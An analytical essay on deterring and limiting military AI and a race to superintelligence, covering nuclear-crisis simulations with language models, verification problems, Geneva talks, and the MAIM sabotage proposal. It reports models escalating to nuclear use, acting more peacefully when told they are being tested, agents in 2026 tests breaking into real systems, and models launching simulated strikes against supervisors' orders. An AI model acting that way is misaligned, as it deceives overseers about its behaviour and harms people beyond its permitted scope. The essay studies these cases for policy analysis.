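Faster breakout makes an agreement harder to police. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, if a secret programme had a 10% chance of succeeding each month, the other side had to catch about 28% of unfinished attempts to deter cheating. At 20% a month, it had to catch about 69%. Above roughly 26%, cheating would be worthwhile even if the other side caught every unfinished attempt, because the programme would too often succeed first. At that speed, inspection can't sustain an agreement unless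 the rival can respond so quickly that the cheater gains little. Nobody knows whether military AI allows breakout that fast, since an army also needs trained crews, battlefield data and the drones themselves.

AI may also speed up military decisions. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI to help it decide and act before its enemies do. Liao worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In 1914 mobilisation schedules left leaders little time to act on their fear of war, and automated systems might leave them only minutes. But Liao also says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. AI might also give leaders more time by detecting an attack sooner or exposing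 a false alarm.

The most serious possibility is that AI could help an attacker find the weapons a country relies on for retaliation. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea. If an attacker has a 50% chance of locating each one, its chance of finding all eight is 0.4%. If better analysis of sonar and satellite data raised the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of finding all eight would rise to 43%. The attacker would then have to destroy them all at once, and a single survivor could still devastate dozens of cities. These figures assume that each submarine is found independently, but a breakthrough in detection might expose them all together.

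Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 showed that aircraft are vulnerable, but no government has publicly shown that it can track a rival's whole submarine fleet. Even an unproven threat to submarines could encourage a government to build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner. The American response to Soviet missiles in the 1970s shows that fear of a first strike can drive an arms build-up even when retaliation is practically certain.

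Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. If a state would gain 20 from sabotage and lose 50 from retaliation, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it once the chance of its being identified falls below 40%. The Latvian report concludes that the drones that appeared near critical infrastructure across Europe in 2025 helped Russia by spreading uncertainty, whoever was responsible.

AI adds to this problem in cyber operations because investigators can learn little about who used a program from where it was made. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that attacks using AI come from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, so a criminal in a third country could use one as easily as the Chinese government could.

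AI may also make it harder to judge a rival's strength. Like Japan's war plan in 1904, military software becomes less useful once the enemy understands it. A government can display a thousand drones at a parade, but it cannot show how well its drones find targets without helping the enemy to deceive the drones. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one. Estimates also go out of date quickly. The Atlantic Council judged that the balance in drone warfare had shifted from Ukraine towards Russia since late 2024 as Russia adapted. If both sides overestimate their software, both may expect to win, which is one of Fearon's explanations for costly wars.

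### Language models in simulated crises

No one has observed AI advising leaders in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, each of the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move and then secretly chose the one it would make. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation represented an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

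Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Launched an all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

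Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side comply. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Time pressure may explain the difference, but each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

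These results are alarming, but they partly reflect the design of the game, which ended with a winner and had no real consequences for the loser. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, perhaps because their countries were at risk.

Models were much more cautious when they answered separate questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to the crisis scenarios, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22%. Averaged across the models, advice to North Korea included a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time, compared with 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because governments have different nuclear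 policies.

The more worrying result is that the advice often changed. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others, so a commander who asked twice might get opposite advice. The study had no human experts for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have been more consistent.

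The same benchmark tested whether models would choose to cooperate with arms control agreements. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused about 70% of the time, while GPT-5.2 and ERNIE 4.5 cooperated more often than not. In a small sample where models could reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Some of the refusals may therefore have occurred because the models could only choose between yes and no.

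Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Each scenario set five factors to high or low. A high chance of success raised the score by 1.14 standard deviations. High civilian casualties lowered it by 0.81, high military casualties by 0.33 and a high economic cost by 0.29. A leader who followed such advice would be easier to deter by making victory unlikely than by raising the economic cost of war. But a "high" economic cost could mean anything from a bad recession to national ruin, so we can infer little about nuclear war from the experiment.

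Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Their average score for willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. Military casualties and economic cost had even less influence than before. Models may therefore look more peaceful in safety tests they can detect than they would be in use.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not strike back. The instructions called the exercise an academic game. Five of the nine launched in most runs of every scenario, even when their side was already winning. When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese, where its reasoning often mentioned the moral consequences. Such differences between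 languages, with the same weapons and payoffs, make it hard to predict what a rival's system would advise.

### Harm that nobody ordered

Threats do much less to prevent harm that no leader decided to cause, and AI agents caused several such incidents in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

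Anthropic disclosed four more incidents between July and September. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

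A threat to retaliate against the United States could not have changed these agents' decisions, but it could have made the companies and the American government more careful beforehand, as the threat of a lawsuit encourages a factory to maintain its boilers. This kind of deterrence is weaker because people can take precautions only against failures they foresee.

The danger would be greater if such an agent entered a rival's military network. The victim would see an intrusion from a foreign company's computers and have to guess whether anyone had ordered it. The American spy plane that strayed over Siberia in 1962 put Soviet leaders in a similar position. If they had treated it as the start of an attack, deterrence would have helped turn a navigation error into a war.

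These incidents involved commercial models in tests, and armed forces may control their own systems more tightly. But the problem extends beyond computer networks. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment in which some of the 12 language models tested launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

### Why limits on AI are hard to check

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. Nearly all of them also have civilian uses, which by itself has not prevented arms control. Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreements depend on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions and how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. Widespread use matters because an inspector would see much more than the weapon, which worsens the trade-off between transparency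 and security.

| Can observers recognise the military version? | How widely used? | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits, with several ways to check them |
| No | Few uses | Nuclear fuel | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Yes | Many uses | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits with few or restricted inspections |
| No | Many uses | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 | Almost no effective limits |

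Satellites are the most useful case because it became harder to tell which ones were weapons. In the 1960s they did only a few jobs, and American intelligence agencies thought they could recognise a bomb in orbit, so the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in space needed no inspections. By the late 1970s satellites served both armies and businesses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. The Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much. Bad relations cannot fully explain these failures, since the two governments signed SALT II and the INF Treaty in the same period.

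Missiles changed in the opposite direction. In 1964 the Soviet space programme and military used the same rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in silos, while space rockets used large, well-known launch sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation helped make SALT I possible, along with the better spy satellites that Vaynman stressed in earlier work with Coe.

A weakness of the theory is that only five technologies fall into the worst category. One of them is the motor vehicle, and armies might have refused to give up trucks no matter how easy they were to inspect. Cases where rivals seriously tried to reach a deal, as with anti-satellite weapons, are better evidence.

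Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into that worst category. The features that make an AI system military may be hidden in its code, and both armed forces and companies are likely to use AI in almost everything. Inspectors checking whether one system complied might need access that would also expose others. Successful missile inspections relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could accept. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent.

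Lamberth and Scharre add that a government could change the software after the inspectors left, which is much easier than building another missile. Devices that monitored the software continuously might solve this, but they could also cause a crisis. If one side updated its systems just before an expected attack, an alert from the devices might look like proof of cheating.

Governments could instead limit something that others can see. If they fear swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. This would be simple but has no chance while Ukraine and Russia depend on these weapons. Governments could also limit behaviour, such as how close an unmanned warship may come to other ships. Vaynman and Volpe also think rules on behaviour are more promising than limits on the technology, although a state can respond to a violation only after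 the damage is done. Such rules don't help with systems that advise generals, because other states can't see how they are used.

Lamberth and Scharre find that a limit's legal status has had little effect on whether states kept it. Fear that others would break the limit too mattered more, as did the weapon's military value compared with the horror it caused. Bans were also easier before armies relied on a weapon. States banned lasers designed to blind people at that stage, and the ban has held. Autonomous weapons are becoming harder to ban as armies deploy more of them.

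A rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons has better prospects. It is simple, only nine governments would have to follow it, and most leaders do not want to give that decision to a machine. Other countries could not check compliance, but this matters less if cheating brings little benefit. A government may see more benefit in cheating if it fears that an attack could kill its leaders before they responded. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter in the 1980s for this reason. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised in some form to keep humans in control.

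### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that also contains the ban on blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, but they still have not agreed on how to define the weapons. The United States issued a voluntary political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

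At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries led by Brazil proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, although its defence depends on drones, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

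The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so a few could block the proposal. Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed to let a group of government experts spend two years developing an "instrument". The text uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026.

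Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But the withdrawals from the landmine ban show that such a treaty can weaken when members have a dangerous neighbour that never joined. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would exclude some of the countries most likely to use the weapons, though it might still stigmatise autonomous weapons that target people.

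### What Washington and Beijing have written down

The United States and China have said more about military AI than they have put on paper.

| Date | What they agreed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts |
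| November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's television interview |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters |

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the nuclear statement in Lima in 2024. It included no way to verify compliance, and neither country gave up any system it had announced.

The incident channel came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither text defines an incident or names the officials who would use the channel. Before the summit, Bessent said the talks had covered AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by groups outside any government,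 according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Deterrence handles these kinds of harm worst. A government whose agent had broken into the other's network could use the channel to explain, but the other government would have to decide whether to believe it.

The terms of the November agreement are much less clear. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the narrower rule, a person could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets, which the broader rule might forbid.

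VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained either version. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

The rule that "a human decides" is simple to state, like Schelling's limits, but an outside observer would find it hard to tell whether a person chose each target, approved a machine's list after a few seconds, or switched on a system and left. The two countries also continue to build the weapons in question. In late September, within a week of the Washington summit, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition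 to build more advanced AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

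## 2025 to 2026: proposals to deter a race to superintelligence

No agreement limits the competition that Bessent set aside. Several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks, and some developers in other countries want to do the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the best-known plan to deter them, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

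Nuclear deterrence discouraged the superpowers from attacking each other but did not limit what they built. MAIM is meant to stop states from racing to build superintelligence. If it worked, fear would limit military competition as an arms control treaty does, which rarely happened in the nuclear age.

### What a state would fear

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states might reach it through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human, which in theory would equal a million researchers. The real gain would be smaller because experiments also take chips and time. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, so a six-month lead would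 equal five years at the old pace.

Rivals would have reason to fear the leading state's AI whether or not that state kept control of it. If it kept control, it might soon invent weapons that removed everyone else's ability to retaliate, for instance by finding every missile submarine. If it lost control, the AI might endanger all countries, including those that had stayed out of the race. A rival might therefore prefer to act before the project was finished. German leaders reasoned in a similar way about Russia in 1914, though they expected to have a few years before Russia became too strong.

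Researchers disagree about whether AI could give one country such dominance. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that recursion could stretch a short lead into an overwhelming one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a leader could get far ahead, because AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

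The sceptics may well be right, but a government can be frightened without proof, as the American response to Soviet missiles in the 1970s showed.

### Sabotage instead of retaliation

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of threats. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects, then move to hidden sabotage and open cyberattacks. As a last resort, it might strike data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Large data centres are hard to protect against these threats. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in.

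In nuclear deterrence by punishment, a state retaliates after an attack. Under MAIM, the state acts first, so Hendrycks and Khoja say it does not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Unlike Iran, the two leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

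The high cost of nuclear war makes the threat of a missile strike hard to believe but leaves the threat of a cyberattack fairly credible, which resembles the stability-instability paradox. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each side would lose 1,000 in an all-out nuclear war, and that a state would lose 100 if its rival achieved AI dominance. A missile strike that was certain to stop the rival's project but carried a 5% risk of nuclear war would have an expected loss of 50, so it would make sense only if the project had a better than even chance of bringing dominance. A cyberattack with a 0.5% risk of war would have an expected loss of only 5, so it would make sense if the chance of dominance were above 5%.

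Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to keep such attacks from escalating. States should explain which activities would provoke which response, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. They could let rivals inspect some facilities, which would help spare data centres that only run everyday services. They should also agree not to fortify their AI projects, because doing so might look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

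### Seeing what a rival is doing

A country that threatens sabotage must know when to carry it out. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Satellites and trade records reveal data centres and chips, but little about new algorithms, which may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. Spies who got close enough to judge a project could also steal its secrets, so the country being spied on would have good reason to keep them out.

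False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a state watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. Its analysts have a 90% chance of recognising the real one and a 10% chance of mistaking any given harmless project for a threat. On average they would raise 1.9 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about two-thirds of the projects they flag for sabotage would be harmless.

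Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without their scheme, and that the scheme at least encourages inspections. The first point is fair, but a government that is ready to sabotage early will do more damage when it misjudges a rival. Inspections would help if states accepted them, but Arnold's warning about spies suggests why they might refuse, since an inspector would see much of what a spy would.

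### Where to draw the line

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis says he thinks recursion could finish in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond after a state crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If those projections are wrong, states could choose an earlier line and enforce it with inspections.

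They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold. This example is only partly reassuring, because a country can avoid the danger by not attacking the power grid, while every AI company wants to automate more of its research. Hendrycks and colleagues would forbid research done entirely by a fleet of AIs but allow research in which AI assists people. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be the early stage of such automation. A company could move from the permitted kind of research to the forbidden kind by handing over one task at a time. Bombing in 1940 and the supply of weapons to Ukraine also escalated in small steps.

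### Whether the threat would be strong enough

Three RAND researchers, including Michael Mazarr, object that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the programme, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja report a similar objection from Abecassis.

Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 20. If the only penalty is losing the project, the state will go ahead unless sabotage has a better than 80% chance of stopping it. If dominance is worth 1,000, sabotage must succeed more than 98% of the time. Sabotage has to be more reliable when dominance is worth more, and MAIM starts from the assumption that dominance is worth an enormous amount. A state that feared losing control of its own AI would value the project less and be easier to deter.

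Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop the project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk, its rivals will at least know what it intends. These effects might slow a race without ending it, and the fortification and refusal to talk could be the start of a war.

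Better protection could make the scheme more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a well-funded project could use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its software. If hackers and agents could no longer get in, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Both sides would also have to understand the rules beforehand, and someone might not receive them, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

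Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also weakens the threat MAIM relies on. Clear evidence of a runaway recursion might make leaders more willing to fight, since Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. The threat would then become credible at the most dangerous moment, when the leading state was close to success and its rivals had little time left.

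Hendrycks and Khoja insist that these dangers come from the race, not their plan. They accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war. Their uncertainty seems justified, because nobody has tried either with superintelligence at stake.

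Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that sabotaging a huge data centre cannot stop people from finding more efficient ways to train AI. As those methods and the chips improve, developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without a huge data centre, leaving saboteurs with no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore see deterrence as a delay, and its value depends on how states use the time. Researchers could make AI safer, but states that expect to fight over AI may also build systems designed to outwit and overpower opponents. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the stand-off should not last for decades.

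### A substitute for an agreement, or a step towards one

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM can stabilise the competition without lengthy treaty negotiations, because states only have to recognise the position they are in. That is the strong claim about deterrence in a new form. But they also recommend several things that states could hardly do without an agreement. They distinguish acting alone from acting together, and think that adding the measures in the right-hand column would make the scheme more stable:

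| | One state acting alone | States acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out about a dangerous project | Spying | Inspection |
| Stopping it | Sabotage | A joint off-switch |

A joint off-switch would combine deterrence with shared control. It would be much safer than missiles, but each government would have to give its rival some power over what may be its most valuable industry. Countries that rejected foreign inspection in the 1930s would not have considered this, since they refused even to let foreigners count their tanks.

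Hendrycks and Khoja concede that only the more minimal forms of MAIM can work without new treaties, and that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections, which few governments would otherwise accept quickly. This is plausible because fear of an expensive and dangerous race helped bring about SALT I. But that agreement took a decade, and both sides kept building weapons in the meantime.

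The history that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model also supports the case for a treaty. They compare a promise not to fortify data centres with the ABM Treaty, a written agreement that was needed to preserve mutual vulnerability even during the Cold War.

States can also threaten force to uphold an agreement. In 2023, as MIRI recalls, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Many states would have accepted that moratorium in advance, whereas under minimal MAIM each state decides for itself what counts as dangerous, and its target may honestly disagree.

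### A limit on computing power

Most treaty proposals for advanced AI would limit something that inspectors can find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. The agreement would ban training any AI system with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Each country would let others check that it was complying. People could keep using existing AI systems.

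The plan focuses on training because it is much easier to detect than running a model. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. Advanced AI chips resemble bomb material in that a small number of factories make nearly all of them, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Monitoring devices would have to distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing company or military secrets, and withstand tampering by the government being monitored. Barnett thinks states that did not trust the devices could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would be simple to verify, but the benefits of existing AI would be lost. A government may also refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres even if it has nothing to hide. Inspectors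 faced the same difficulty with Saddam Hussein's palaces in Iraq.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could do some of the inspecting. A program could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the work was permitted, so no foreign official would learn anything else. This would greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security if it worked, but both governments would have to trust the same program. Arnold also objects that a plan should not depend on tools that do not yet exist.

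Time may be the worst problem. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. Suppose a dangerous system would take 100,000 chips to train today. If the chips and the training time stayed the same, the number needed would fall as follows:

| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after two years | Chips needed after four years |
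|---|---|---|
| 3 times | About 11,000 | About 1,200 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 10 |
| 60 times | About 28 | Less than one |

A limit on large data centres would remain useful for years at the slowest rate, but at the fastest it would be nearly worthless by the time diplomats had finished negotiating. The draft would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Governments could regularly interview leading researchers and watch for any who disappeared into secret programmes, but ideas would be much harder to police than factories, and interviews would be pointless if AI systems could do the research themselves.

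A state could not easily undo a violation, either. The files that make up a leading open model total about one terabyte, small enough for a portable hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. Inspectors could watch the Soviet Union blow up a silo, but Barnett says nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a dangerous AI system has been deleted. An agreement would therefore have to be in place before anyone built the system it was meant to prevent.

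Barnett concludes that governments should preserve the option of a limit even if they don't yet want one. They could track existing chips, stop smuggling, keep chip-making equipment in few countries and fund research on monitoring. These measures would not slow AI development by themselves. They would be a less disruptive precaution than a halt, and would also be useful to a government that wanted only to require safety tests.

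Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. Barnett expects that leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own companies will also be worried enough to punish a violator. In 1933, American and British delegates suspected Japan of breaking the naval limits but could not agree on a response. A violator with nuclear weapons would be harder to punish.

Any limit would also have to be acceptable to the country that was behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. China might see a limit on training at today's level as another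 attempt to preserve an American lead, but if the limit were delayed until China caught up, the dangerous systems could already exist.

Rendall and colleagues list newer proposals, including William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, both from 2026. They doubt that any restriction can last indefinitely, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

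### Promising not to use the lead

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals instead of slowing its AI development. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, since a state that gained overwhelming power might break the promises it made when it was weaker.

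Some of the usual ways to show good faith would fail, including doing something expensive. A peaceful government and an aggressive one would both pay to avoid a preventive attack, and the aggressive one would pay more because it also hopes to dominate the world later. Spending money now therefore doesn't show what a government will do later.

A promise is more convincing if whoever makes it would lose something by breaking it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. It would be hard to put enough at risk, because a country with superintelligence might not need the chips or might take them back by force. A country could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or train its AI systems to refuse to help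 violate another country's sovereignty. Rivals would then need proof that no unrestricted version existed, which is at least as hard to provide as proof that there was no secret training.

American promises of restraint may not need complete proof to prevent a war. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and expects to lose 40 in a preventive war. It will attack only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 40%. Suppose it sees an 80% chance of each of three things: that AI can bring dominance, that the United States will get there first, and that the United States would then use its power. The product is about 51%, so the rival attacks. If American promises reduce the last figure to 60%, the product falls to about 38% and the rival does not attack.

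Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss such reassurance, saying that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. The example shows why they dismiss it too quickly, but it depends on the rival's doubts about the technology. If the rival became certain that the United States was about to achieve dominance, promises alone would have to reduce the last figure below 40%, and Patell and Guest admit that the measures available now would probably not be enough. Their proposal works best early, when rivals are least likely to attack anyway. It also does not reduce the dangers of losing control, because a country can sincerely promise not to conquer anyone and still build an AI that it cannot control.

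### Whether there is a race to stop

Those who want the United States to race usually assume that China will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view by giving each outcome a numerical value for each state, and then revise those values. A higher value means a better outcome for that state, and the values are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Who races | Value according to supporters of racing | Revised value |
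|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state | 4 | 3 |
| Both states | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 0 |

Under the values supporters assign to each outcome, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to both states racing, because haste increases the risk of war and of losing control of AI. They also assign a lower value to racing alone, because a lead may not bring dominance.

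The revision helps less than it seems to, because a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even a small chance that the rival will race is therefore a reason to race. The case for restraint depends on holding back making the rival less likely to race. If racing would certainly make the rival race too, racing is worth 1, and holding back is better as long as it brings the rival's chance of racing below two in three.

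Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If a shared race were worth −1 instead of 1, a state would do better to stay out even if its rival raced. Much of the disagreement about racing is over how these two outcomes compare. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere was the most anyone should accept.

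Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose a race, start a war or lose control of AI, and that it may be provoking a contest that China has not yet joined. They see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. This is useful evidence that a race is not inevitable, but outsiders can learn little about secret programmes from public statements, and China ended its long restraint over nuclear weapons without announcing it.

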